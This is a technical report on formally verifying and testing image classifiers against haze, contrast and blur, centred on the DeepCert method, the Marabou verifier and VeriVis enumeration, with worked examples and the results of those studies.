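# Certifying image classifiers against haze, blur and contrast change

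## Corrupted images and what a robustness certificate says

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label, such as "50 km/h sign" or "80 km/h sign", from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, programs with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled examples. A network that does well on clear pictures may still mislabel the same scenes in haze, through an unfocused lens or in harsh light. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that such errors cannot occur within limits stated beforehand. They usually prove a narrow, exact claim about a single picture, called a robustness certificate.

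### Pictures as numbers, classifiers as arithmetic

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A grey picture has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Many experiments use colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each.

A classifier turns the list of numbers into a label layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, sums the results and adds a constant. It then usually applies a rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer normally skips the ReLU and produces one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) defines its classifiers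 this way.

After training, the weights stay fixed, so the classifier is a large formula, and one can ask how low a quantity in it can go as the input varies over a given range. Here, that quantity is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the wrong labels. The classifier's answer is right as long as this difference is positive.

### How far haze moves a picture

A corruption is a change to a whole image with a natural cause, such as haze, blur or a shift in contrast. The corruption level, written ε, is the number for its strength, with 0 for the unchanged image. For haze, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, a method that combines testing with proof, use about the simplest formula possible. Each pixel value x becomes

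x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze. The formula mixes the picture with a flat sheet of colour, and at ε = 1 only the sheet remains. White haze (C = 1) at level 0.4 lifts a black pixel from 0 to 0.4 and a mid-grey one from 0.5 to 0.7. Their contrast formula is x′ = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), with a cut-off at 0 and 1. At level 0.4 it turns a pixel of 0.8 fully white and a pixel of 0.2 fully black. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours.

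These changes are very large by the standards of verification research. Most of that research has used a pixel-wise bound (an "L-infinity bound" in the literature), which limits how much each pixel may change independently of the others. The bound is typically tiny because researchers were originally worried about attackers making changes too slight for a person to see. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes image benchmarks with bounds of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, or about 0.004 to 0.031. White haze at level 0.032 changes a black pixel by more than the largest of these bounds.

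Widening the bound until it includes the haze does not help. At a bound of 0.4, every pixel between 0.1 and 0.9 can change to 0.5 independently, so a picture without very dark or very bright spots can become a plain grey rectangle, which no useful classifier would still label "50 km/h". Haze also changes thousands of pixels by a large amount, but a single number determines all of those changes. In six traffic-sign pictures that Paterson and colleagues list for one small network, a pixel-wise change of 0.002 to 0.010 was enough to produce a wrong label, while haze had to reach a level between 0.451 and 0.830.

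### Local robustness

Take one picture, x, with correct label c, and a range of levels from 0 to some limit p. The corruption set consists of every image g(x, ε) that the corruption formula g produces as ε runs over that range. For haze it is a straight line segment in the space of all pictures, running from the clear picture towards the flat sheet of colour. The classifier has local robustness at x if it gives the correct label to the whole corruption set. In symbols, with f_j for the score of label j:

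f_c(g(x, ε)) > f_j(g(x, ε)) for every ε from 0 to p and every wrong label j.

A certificate is a proof of this statement for one image, one set of weights and one corruption set. Changing any of them requires a new proof, even if the change is only another hour of training or a second photograph of the same road sign taken a metre closer. A certificate for white haze does not cover brown haze, or white haze with a little blur.

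Testing cannot provide the guarantee that a certificate does, however many corruption levels the tester tries. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with rotation. A tester who tries a million angles between 0° and 90°, and sees correct answers at 30° and 30.00009°, still can't be certain that the classifier is correct at the angles between those two.

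### A proof for two pixels

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. How it works is easiest to see on a picture with two pixels, (0.8, 0.2), bright on the left and dark on the right. White haze at level ε turns it into

(0.8 + 0.2ε, 0.2 + 0.8ε).

Suppose the classifier has one ReLU, and its label is right when ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 is positive, which means the left pixel, x₁, must be brighter than the right pixel, x₂, by more than 0.3. Does the label stay right for all haze up to level 0.4?

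One approach is constraint solving. The verifier writes the conditions for an error as constraints: ε lies between 0 and 0.4, x₁ and x₂ follow the haze formula, and the score is zero or less. If no values satisfy all of these, no error exists. The ReLU bends at zero, so the verifier treats its two straight pieces as separate cases. Where x₁ − x₂ is positive, the score is 0.3 − 0.6ε, which falls to zero only at ε = 0.5, outside the range. Where x₁ − x₂ is zero or below, ε must be at least 1, which is also outside the range. Neither case has a solution, so the classifier is robust up to ε = 0.4. Paterson and colleagues encode haze this way for real networks, and a network is robust if and only if its constraints have no solution.

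Each ReLU has two cases, so the number of combinations doubles with every ReLU. The competition still includes a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only 300 ReLUs each. Each network therefore has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Solvers rule out most of these without checking them one by one, but the exact problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case. *E-Globe* (2026) gives this as the reason exact methods scale poorly to large networks.

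Bound propagation takes less computation. The verifier calculates a range for each pixel, then a range for each unit in the next layer, and so on until it has a lower bound on the score. For haze up to 0.4, the left pixel lies between 0.8 and 0.88 and the right one between 0.2 and 0.52. The smallest difference these ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28, so the lower bound on the score is 0.28 − 0.3 = −0.02. Because this is below zero, the calculation does not certify the classification.

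The score of −0.02 does not reveal an error either, because it belongs to a picture that the haze formula never produces: (0.8, 0.52), whose left half is clear and whose right half sits in haze of level 0.4. Bounding the pixels separately ignores the fact that they share one ε. If the verifier keeps the shared ε, the difference is 0.6 − 0.6ε, which is at least 0.36 over the range, so the lowest score is 0.06 and the classifier is proved robust. The true limit is ε = 0.5, where the score reaches zero, but separate ranges prove robustness only below ε = 0.375. An older pixel-wise bound does worse still, because this classifier tolerates independent changes of just under 0.15 per pixel, and haze moves the dark pixel that far by level 0.19.

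Real networks have many layers of ReLUs, and each ReLU makes the bounds less precise. This happens even when the verifier keeps track of ε, because it replaces the bent function with straight lines above and below it. The resulting bounds are always valid but often too loose, which leads to false alarms like the −0.02. Splitting the haze range in two can fix this, even with the crude method of bounding each pixel separately. From 0 to 0.2, the left pixel is at least 0.8 and the right one at most 0.36, so the score is at least 0.8 − 0.36 − 0.3 = 0.14. From 0.2 to 0.4, the left pixel is at least 0.84 and the right one at most 0.52, so the score is at least 0.02. Both bounds are positive, which proves robustness up to 0.4.

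Researchers call this combination of bounding and splitting branch-and-bound. The verifier can split the range of the input, as here, or it can pick a ReLU and treat its two pieces separately, which *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes as fixing a unit to its active or inactive case. Haze has only one dimension, and Brückner and Lomuscio note that splitting the input works particularly well when the input has few dimensions.

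### The corruption layer

Ordinary verifiers take a network and a range for each of its inputs, with no way to specify a corruption such as haze. Mohapatra and colleagues solve this by adding a layer in front of the network that takes the corruption level as input and outputs the corrupted image. In the two-pixel example, this layer has weights 0.2 and 0.8 and constants 0.8 and 0.2, and the enlarged network has a single input, ε. Any verifier that handles pixel-wise bounds can then work on a range of ε instead, and the link between the pixels is kept because it is part of the network.

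The layer's constants are different for each picture, and the layer can use only operations that the verifier supports. Brightness and contrast changes require clipping values to between 0 and 1, which can be written with two ReLUs as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

Mohapatra and colleagues tested the corruption layer on 200 random test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. One corruption shifts the lightness of every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, treating each pixel's range separately certified an average shift of 0.00043, far less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. The corruption layer raised this to 0.047, and also splitting the range raised it to 0.244. A grid search found actual errors at 0.263 on average, so the certified shift could not have been much larger. The network was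 the same throughout, which shows that a tiny certified level can result from a crude proof as well as from a fragile classifier.

### When the verifier has no answer

A verifier either proves local robustness, produces a counterexample (an image in the corruption set that the classifier gets wrong), or stops without an answer, sometimes because it runs out of time. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier, such as bound propagation without splitting, may not reach one however long it runs. Classifiers that vote over many randomly corrupted copies of an image need a different, statistical certificate.

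A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every question only if it has unlimited time. The best tools in the 2026 competition ran bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, and the benchmarks went up to an image network with 138 million parameters. But Ladner and colleagues also report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions open in a trial with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. Those questions all used pixel-wise bounds and covered six much smaller networks.

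Those open cases make certified accuracy, the field's standard summary figure, harder to interpret. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that have been certified for a stated set of changes. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 2/255, one of the six networks had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of cases left open. Another, a wider version of the first, had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% left open. The true share of robust images is between 66% and 73% for the narrower network and between 60% and 75% for the wider one, so either could be the more robust.

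### The other meaning of certification

In aviation, where engineers would like to use such proofs, "certificate" already has a legal meaning. EU law defines certification as recognition, after an appropriate assessment, that a product, part or organisation complies with the applicable requirements (EUR-Lex). A "product" here is an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. Under Article 11, in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness and environmental protection* (2018), the design of a product must be certified and receives a type certificate. A mathematical certificate for a hazy photograph is not a certificate in this legal sense, and could at most serve as one item of evidence in an application.

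The application would need much more than a robustness certificate. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing alongside data quality, a clear description of where the system may operate, human oversight and monitoring after deployment. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) also observes that a certifiable system should ideally have global robustness, meaning stable answers around every possible input, while existing proofs are mostly local. No classifier that uses more than one label can literally meet that standard, because its label must change somewhere, and some slight disturbance will change the label of any image close enough to that boundary.

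EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace have nevertheless studied formal mathematical methods for assessing robustness. Their report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) concluded that the tools needed further development to cope with larger models. The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, ED-324, is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG 114*, the working group responsible for it, gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for publication.

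## DeepCert: testing and proof on traffic signs and small photographs

Paterson and colleagues developed DeepCert to help engineers choose among trained networks, since a certificate for one hazy picture is of little use in making that choice. They presented it in 2021 at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. The method takes a set of networks and a collection of labelled pictures, and searches for the level of haze, contrast change or blur at which each network stops labelling each picture correctly. Engineers can run the search with tests, which are fast, or with proofs, which are slow but cover every level in a range.

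### The search loop

For each network and picture, DeepCert first checks that the network labels the clear picture correctly. If it doesn't, the limit is 0. Otherwise, DeepCert searches for the limit by repeatedly encoding the corruption at some level ε, checking whether the network still gives the right label, and picking the next ε to try.

Encoding and checking differ between tests and proofs. A test corrupts the picture at exactly one level and runs the network on the result, while a proof covers every corruption level from 0 up to ε. Both give a yes or no answer.

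DeepCert picks the next level by binary search. It starts with a lower level of 0 and an upper level of 1, and in each round it tries the level halfway between them. That level replaces the lower one after a pass and the upper one after a failure. In the experiments, the search stopped once the two were less than 0.002 apart. That takes nine rounds, because the gap halves each time and 1/512 is about 0.00195, so every level it tries is a multiple of 1/512.

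Nine classifications per picture take very little computation, so Paterson and colleagues could test every picture in their test sets. Proofs take more. The public version of the tool, a Python package called Contextual Robustness, sends the verifier a separate query for each wrong label in each round of its proof search (*Source code for contextual_robustness.formal*). With seven speed signs there are six wrong labels, so nine rounds can take up to 54 queries for a single picture.

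DeepCert uses the limits to draw accuracy curves, which plot the share of pictures that a network still gets right against ε. According to Contextual Robustness' *Source code for contextual_robustness.reporting*, the value at level 0.3 is the share of pictures whose limit is at least 0.3, and the program does not classify the pictures again at that level. The curve can therefore never rise as ε increases, and any mistake in the limits also affects the curve. If a network fails on a picture at 0.1, recovers, and fails again at 0.36, and the search finds only the later failure, the curve counts the picture as correct at 0.1.

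The other main output is a set of counterexample pictures. For each class, the program picks a picture whose limit is close to the class average and shows the clear and corrupted versions one above the other. These pictures are probably the most practical part of the method, because a road operator who can't interpret a limit of 0.45 can still look at a hazy sign and judge whether the local weather ever gets that bad.

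### Formulas for haze, contrast and blur

For haze, DeepCert uses the mixing formula x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC. For contrast, it uses x′ = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), with values cut off at 0 and 1. Paterson and colleagues intend the contrast formula for cameras with a fixed aperture and for scenes with an extreme range of light. The cut-off destroys information, because two bright greys that reach 1 become the same white.

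For blur, the pixel in row i and column j becomes a weighted average of the pixels around it:

x′(i, j) = Σ α(k, l) · x(i + k, j + l),

where k and l each run from −d to d, and the weights α add up to one. The weights follow a Gaussian curve, the bell shape, so near neighbours count for more than distant ones. A wider bell gives a stronger blur.

The paper defines ε as proportional to the width of the bell (its standard deviation), but the public code uses a different formula. In Contextual Robustness' *Source code for contextual_robustness.transforms*, the window is 17 by 17 pixels and the standard deviation works out to 8.5/(20 − 19.99ε) pixels. Nearly all the serious blurring therefore happens in the top third of the scale. The standard deviation is about 0.43 pixels at level 0, 0.85 at level 0.5, 1.4 at level 0.7 and 4.2 at level 0.9. At level 1 the bell is so wide that the blur is a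 plain average over the whole window, which is more than half as wide as the picture.

The code also blurs the picture at level 0, where it should leave it unchanged. Each pixel keeps only about 58% of its own value and takes the rest from its neighbours. Blur and haze limits are not comparable, even though both range from 0 to 1. At 0.5, haze replaces half of the picture with white, while blur smears each pixel by less than a pixel's width.

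### What the verifier receives

For proofs, DeepCert uses Marabou, a complete verifier that several of its authors also helped to write. Marabou works by constraint solving, as in the two-pixel example. Write x̄ for the clear picture, x for the hazy one, y for the network's scores and c for the correct label. For haze up to a level p, the constraints are:

- y = M(x), so the scores are the ones that network M computes from the hazy picture;
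- 0 ≤ ε ≤ p;
- xᵢ = (1 − ε)x̄ᵢ + εC for every pixel value i;
- yⱼ ≥ y_c for at least one wrong label j.

Together they describe an error, and any values that satisfy them contain a hazy picture that Marabou can return as a counterexample. A tie between two labels also counts as an error, which is the cautious choice.

Haze suits Marabou because the clear picture's pixel values x̄ᵢ are fixed during the proof, so the haze constraint, rearranged as xᵢ = x̄ᵢ + (C − x̄ᵢ)ε, is linear in ε. DeepCert passes this relation to Marabou as constraints and needs no corruption layer, but the mathematical question is the same.

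Paterson and colleagues proved robustness only for haze. They tested contrast and blur, and none of their contrast or blur results is a certificate.

### Speed signs in haze

The first study uses part of the German Traffic Sign benchmark, a public collection of road sign photographs. Paterson and colleagues kept only the signs for seven speed limits (30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h), which gave them 11,220 training and 4,110 test pictures, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. The second study uses CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training and 1,000 test pictures in each of its ten classes.

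They trained six networks for each collection, in pairs of similar size. Four of the six were plain ReLU networks, two small and two large. The other two were convolutional networks, which apply the same small group of weights at every position in the picture and usually do better on images. On clear pictures, the accuracies were:

| Type of network | Speed signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU | 1A: 81.6%, 1B: 84.7% | 4A: 49.11%, 4B: 47.45% |
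| Large ReLU | 2A: 86.8%, 2B: 86.6% | 5A: 53.20%, 5B: 53.04% |
| Convolutional | 3A: 98.8%, 3B: 98.4% | 6A: 84.07%, 6B: 85.17% |

An engineer using this table would pick 3A for the speed signs. In the haze tests, 3A stayed ahead for most of the range, but 3B overtook it at a haze level of about 0.7. The lead changed much earlier among the plain ReLU networks. 2A is the most accurate of the four on clear pictures, but its accuracy fell so quickly that others beat it in even a little haze.

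The ranking also depends on the type of corruption. Under contrast changes, 3B did better than 3A. Network 2B did fairly well in haze but poorly under contrast changes. Paterson and colleagues conclude that no single network is likely to be best in all conditions, and suggest that a system with a haze sensor could switch networks as the haze thickens. That seems reasonable, but someone would first have to convert the sensor's reading into ε, which is only a stand-in for the density of real haze.

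The curves for separate classes can be misleading. For both convolutional networks, haze barely affects results for the 50 km/h class, because the networks label a blank white picture "50 km/h". At level 1, haze turns every sign into that same blank picture, so the networks label the 50 km/h signs correctly by luck and get the other six classes wrong. They label a 30 km/h sign "50 km/h", for instance. A certificate establishes that the label is correct, so a proof covering a 50 km/h sign all the way to level 1 could be valid, but at high corruption levels a correct label isn't evidence that the network recognizes the sign.

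Network 3B copes better than 3A with haze on 30 km/h signs, but worse on 70 km/h signs. At low haze levels, 3B misclassified a number of 70 km/h pictures that 3A classified correctly. Paterson and colleagues recommend that an engineer who wants to use 3B look for a common feature in those pictures, then retrain the network with more examples or add a safeguard.

### The same tests on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is harder because its classes range from aeroplanes to frogs, and the pictures within a class vary much more than road signs do. The best network again changed as haze increased. The convolutional networks did far better than the rest under most conditions, but they did worse than the simpler networks when blur exceeded level 0.7, which is a standard deviation of about 1.4 pixels by the formula in the public code. So the networks that look best in the table above are the worst choice for a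 badly focused camera.

Single classes moved around here too. In blur, 6A was less accurate on cats than 6B was, until the level passed 0.7.

### Proofs for the smallest networks

All the results so far come from tests. Paterson and colleagues also ran proofs on four of the twelve networks, the small ReLU networks 1A, 1B, 4A and 4B, with 30 pictures for each. These are the least accurate networks in each study. For the speed signs, the researchers used the first 30 pictures that a network correctly labelled as 70 km/h, so those proofs cover one class out of seven. DeepCert produced no certificates for 3A or 3B, the networks an engineer would want certified.

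On the speed signs, the proofs gave the same haze limits as the tests for all 30 pictures. They also allowed a comparison with the more usual kind of robustness, because Paterson and colleagues had Marabou find a pixel-wise limit for every picture as well. They list six of the pictures:

| Picture | Pixel-wise limit, 1A | Pixel-wise limit, 1B | Haze limit, 1A | Haze limit, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
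| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

For picture 4, 1B has the higher pixel-wise limits, but 1A has the higher haze limits. The same is true for picture 52, although the paper's text says the opposite, contradicting its own numbers. For picture 114, the pixel-wise limits are equal, but 1A withstands twice as much haze as 1B.

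The equal values are weaker evidence than they look, because the search moves in steps of 1/512. The pixel-wise limits of 0.002, 0.006 and 0.010 are one, three and five of those steps, so two networks that share the value 0.002 could have true limits that differ several times over. The reversals for pictures 4 and 52 are stronger evidence, because the pixel-wise limits there are two steps apart. These two cases are enough to show that a pixel-wise certificate can't replace a haze certificate, even for deciding which of two networks is more robust. Six selected pictures can't show how often the two measures disagree.

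### A truck in light haze

The test and proof results conflicted once on CIFAR-10, for sample 14, a picture of a truck. Testing gave network 4A a haze limit of 0.365, but Marabou found an error at 0.0723, about a fifth of that level.

Paterson and colleagues list the network's label at ten levels. The label is "truck", which is correct, at 0.002, 0.035 and 0.05, and "automobile" at 0.0723, 0.1 and 0.15. It is "truck" again at 0.18, 0.2 and a level printed as 0.03, which is probably a misprint for 0.3, since it appears between 0.2 and 0.365 in a list that otherwise rises. The label is "bird" at 0.365.

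So the network gets the truck wrong in light haze and right in thicker haze. This is odd but possible. As haze increases, the picture moves along a straight line in pixel space. Along that line, each score of a ReLU network is made of straight segments that meet where a ReLU switches on or off. The score for "truck" can therefore fall below the score for "automobile" and later rise above it again.

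The paper doesn't list the levels that either search tried. They can be reconstructed, though, because the starting range is known and each possible result of a binary search has only one path leading to it. Contextual Robustness' *Source code for contextual_robustness.test* contains the rule for the tests, and the proofs follow the same rule with ranges in place of single levels. The limit of 0.365 corresponds to 187/512, and 0.0723 to 37/512. The following table is a reconstruction from those two numbers, not a published log:

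| Round | Test at this level | Result | Proof from 0 up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | wrong | 0.5 | error exists |
| 2 | 0.25 | right | 0.25 | error exists |
| 3 | 0.375 | wrong | 0.125 | error exists |
| 4 | 0.3125 | right | 0.0625 | proved |
| 5 | 0.3438 | right | 0.0938 | error exists |
| 6 | 0.3594 | right | 0.0781 | error exists |
| 7 | 0.3672 | wrong | 0.0703 | proved |
| 8 | 0.3633 | right | 0.0742 | error exists |
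| 9 | 0.3652 | wrong | 0.0723 | error exists |

In round 2, the test at 0.25 returns the label "truck", so the search raises its lower level to 0.25 and tests nothing below that again. It therefore misses the whole failing stretch, which runs at least from 0.0723 to 0.15. The remaining seven rounds locate a different failure, above 0.25, to three decimal places.

In the proof search, round 2 covers everything from 0 to 0.25. That range includes the failing stretch, so Marabou finds an error and the search moves down. The search ends with a proof up to 0.0703 and an error no higher than 0.0723. The certificate for this truck stops at 0.0703. The limit in the paper is slightly higher because it marks the error.

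### Why binary search is safe for proofs

Binary search works when the answer is "yes" everywhere below a single point and "no" everywhere above it. A dictionary can be searched this way because its words are in order. If the page in front of you begins with "M", the word "haze" is on an earlier page, and you can ignore every page after it.

Proofs have this structure because their corruption sets are nested. The set of pictures with haze from 0 up to p lies inside the set for any higher level q. A proof for q therefore also covers p, and an actual error in the set for p rules out a proof for q. This means the search loses nothing when it discards half of the range.

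Single tests do not have this structure, because a correct label at level 0.25 does not imply a correct label at 0.1. If a binary search over single tests finds any errors, it still ends at a real one, but that may not be the error at the lowest level.

Testing can therefore err only by overestimating the limit, which is the wrong direction to err in safety work. If the reported limit comes from a real error, the true limit can't be higher, but it can be much lower. Testing every multiple of 0.05 would have caught this particular error at 0.1, though grids and random samples can miss errors too.

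Sample 14 is the only disagreement that Paterson and colleagues report in 120 searches (30 pictures for each of four networks). This is fairly encouraging for testing, which they say may find the right limit in most cases. But half of the searches used pictures of one type of road sign, and all used small networks. A larger network has more ReLUs and so more places where a score can bend. The study can't show whether 3A or 6A have more of these hidden stretches, because nobody ran the proofs that would reveal them.

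The disagreement also affects the accuracy curves. The curve for 4A includes sample 14 as correct at every haze level up to 0.365, even where the network labels the truck as an automobile. One picture in 10,000 makes no visible difference to the curve, but nobody knows how many other pictures are miscounted in this way.

### Contrast could have been proved too

Paterson and colleagues used only testing for contrast. The contrast formula looks awkward for Marabou because ε appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the result is not linear in ε. A change of variable removes this difficulty. The derivation below is new to this report.

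Let t = 1/(1 − ε). Then ε = 1 − 1/t, and the fraction in the contrast formula becomes

(x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) = tx − 0.5(t − 1) = 0.5 + t(x − 0.5).

For a fixed clear picture, this is a straight line in t. The formula is also easier to understand, since it multiplies each value's distance from mid-grey by t. As ε goes from 0 to p, t takes every value from 1 to 1/(1 − p) exactly once, so the corruption set is the same. To prove robustness up to ε = 0.4, the verifier lets t range from 1 to 5/3. At t = 5/3, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.5 + (5/3)(0.1), or about 0.667, as in the original formula.

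The remaining step, the cut-off at 0 and 1, equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), where z is the stretched value. Marabou has supported ReLUs from the beginning, so Paterson and colleagues could have given it this query in 2021.

The proof would be somewhat harder than for haze, but less so than one would expect from 6,144 ReLUs, two for each of 3,072 colour values. At most one ReLU per value is in doubt. A value above mid-grey can only move towards white, so its first ReLU is always on, and a value below mid-grey can only move towards black, so its second is always off. For contrast changes up to 0.4, values between 0.2 and 0.8 never go past black or white, so neither of their ReLUs switches. A picture mostly of middle tones should therefore be only a little harder to verify than the same picture in haze.

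Newer versions of Marabou make the encoding easier still, with a built-in "Clip" constraint that does the cut-off directly (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). Marabou can also record its reasoning for a separate program to check, but this works for ReLUs and not yet for Clip, so anyone who wants a checkable proof would do better with the two ReLUs.

Gaussian blur has no such shortcut. Each of the 289 weights in the 17 by 17 window follows its own curve as ε changes, so each blurred pixel does too, and no single change of variable makes all these curves linear. Other researchers later found ways to prove robustness to other kinds of blur, such as blur caused by camera shake.

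### The tool and its later use

The code, the networks and a modified version of Marabou are public. DeepCert's web page accurately describes formal verification as available for "a subset of the problem space". The package can test haze, contrast and blur, and users can add their own formulas. For proofs, it includes two encodings, white haze and pixel-wise bounds. Users who want a proof for brown haze or contrast have to write the encoding themselves, though for brown haze that means changing little more than one line.

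The Contextual Robustness software requires a Python version between 3.5 and 3.8, none of which the Python developers still maintain. Tests need a network in the TensorFlow format, while proofs also accept ONNX and NNet. If the network's last step converts scores into probabilities, the user has to remove that step before a proof, which doesn't change which label comes first. The commercial solver Gurobi is optional, but proofs are much faster with it, according to the instructions in Contextual Robustness' *Examples*.

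The same instructions include scripts for both studies. The test scripts run all six networks on every test picture. The proof scripts use 35 pictures for the speed signs and 50 for CIFAR-10, whereas the paper used 30, so they do not repeat the published proofs exactly.

The handling of time limits is a more serious weakness. When Marabou runs out of time on a query, the proof search stops with an error message instead of marking the picture as undecided. Contextual Robustness' *Source code for contextual_robustness.base* saves the results only after the last picture, so one difficult picture can make the user lose the results for the whole batch. This may never happen with small networks, but undecided cases are normal with larger ones, and a tool for comparing networks needs some way to count them.

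Much of the later work comes from people who also worked on DeepCert. Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett worked on both DeepCert and *Marabou 2.0*, which uses DeepCert's haze queries as one of four speed benchmarks. Wu and colleagues took these queries from network 2A, one of the large ReLU networks for which the 2021 DeepCert paper had no proofs. Of the 745 queries across the four benchmarks, the new version of Marabou ran 428 at least twice as fast as an early version, and 263 at least ten times as fast. Typical peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. These figures mix haze with very different problems, such as robots that get stuck in loops, but they suggest that the software of the time was part of the reason the 2021 proofs covered only small networks.

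Wu, Barrett and their DeepCert co-author Corina Păsăreanu also tried to move beyond simple formulas. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) replaces the formula with an image generator trained to model changes such as bad weather. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) eventually applied Marabou to contrast, along with noise and brightness, on a problem of interest to Airbus.

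## Testing with corrupted images: enumeration, sampling and benchmarks

A grid with a test every 0.05 from 0 to 1 would have caught the truck error that DeepCert's binary search skipped, so the miss came from the search method rather than from testing itself. The grid takes 21 tests, compared with nine for the binary search. It can still miss errors, because a failing stretch narrower than 0.05 can fit between two grid levels.

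Testing only requires running the network, so it works on networks of any size, including commercial services whose weights are secret. For some corruptions, testing can be exhaustive.

### Listing every image

Computers usually store a pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A corruption level can take infinitely many values, but after rounding, many of them produce the same picture. Pei, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, used this fact to build VeriVis, a program that lists every distinct picture a transformation can produce and runs the classifier on each one. If the classifier passes them all, the result is as good as a proof because every possible picture has been tested.

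Brightness is the simplest case. VeriVis adds the same number to every pixel value and rounds the result, so adding 10.2 gives the same picture as adding 10.3. Shifts between −100 and 100 therefore produce only 200 changed pictures. For contrast, VeriVis multiplies every value by a factor called the gain. A pixel of value n reaches the value m when the gain is m/n, so the picture can change only at these ratios. There are at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 of them, and Pei and colleagues count 32,512 for gains between 0.5 and 2.

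Neither count depends on the size of the picture, because a larger picture still has only 256 possible values per pixel. The count for rotation does depend on size, because each pixel moves along its own circle and the picture changes whenever any pixel jumps to a new position.

| Change | Range | Images at 224 × 224 pixels | Images at 299 × 299 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 200 |
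| Contrast | gain 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| Average blur | windows 2 to 10 pixels wide | 9 | 9 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 225,552 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 810,000 |

In the worst case, the number of pictures to check grows with the square of the number of pixels for rotation and with the cube for shear. Combining two changes multiplies their counts, so contrast and brightness together give 6.5 million pictures. Enumeration is infeasible when each pixel can change independently. Even if the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph can each only stay the same or move up or down by 1/255, the number of combinations has 1,466 digits.

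Average blur has a small count for a different reason. It replaces each pixel with the plain average of a square window whose width is a whole number, so there are nine blurred pictures by definition. VeriVis does not cover Gaussian blur, whose width can vary continuously. Rounding would make the list of Gaussian-blurred pictures finite too, but each blurred pixel depends on its neighbours, so every picture would need its own list.

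A list of gains is also complete for only one way of rounding. The image changes at the ratios m/n if the software rounds down, but at other gains if it rounds to the nearest whole number.

Pei and colleagues did not apply their method to DeepCert's haze formula, but haze produces a limited number of different pictures. White haze raises a pixel of value x to 255 in 255 − x steps. Adding up the steps for every possible x gives 255 + 254 + … + 1 = 32,640, so the whole range from clear to blank white contains at most 32,641 different pictures, whatever the size of the photograph. VeriVis checked nearly the same number of contrast changes on VGG-19, a large classifier, in 225 seconds per photograph on a laptop with a graphics processor. Enumeration could therefore have determined whether haze changes the classifications of DeepCert's convolutional networks, for which Paterson and colleagues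 had no proofs. The result would cover only pictures with rounded pixel values, whereas Marabou's proofs also cover the values in between, but this matters little for a camera that outputs whole numbers.

### What VeriVis found

Pei and colleagues tried 12 transformations on 15 systems: six classifiers trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), five commercial image services and four networks that steer a car. They counted a violation whenever a classifier gave a transformed picture a different label from the one it gave the clear picture. This criterion is weaker than local robustness, because a classifier that gives the clear picture and all its transformed versions the same wrong label has no violations.

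On average over ten photographs, the six ImageNet classifiers changed their label at 22 to 43 of the 200 brightness levels, and at 3,219 to 8,596 of the 32,512 contrast levels. Google's image service changed its label at 82 brightness levels and Microsoft's at about 100. Ten photographs are too few to rank the systems, but enough to show that such violations were common.

The paper's headline result is that VeriVis verified 31.7% of images on average. That figure appears to come from one network, MobileNet, and four transformations that need little computation (median blur, erosion, dilation and reflection), whose shares of 28.5%, 34.6%, 31.0% and 32.8% respectively average 31.7%. It does not cover brightness, contrast or haze.

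The location of the violations is more useful to anyone designing a test. In one example with average blur, MobileNet failed more or less consistently once the window was wider than six pixels. Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern for brightness or most other transformations. Binary search is unreliable in such cases, so the truck result was probably not a one-off. A search that follows the slope of the network's error also did badly, and VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as it did.

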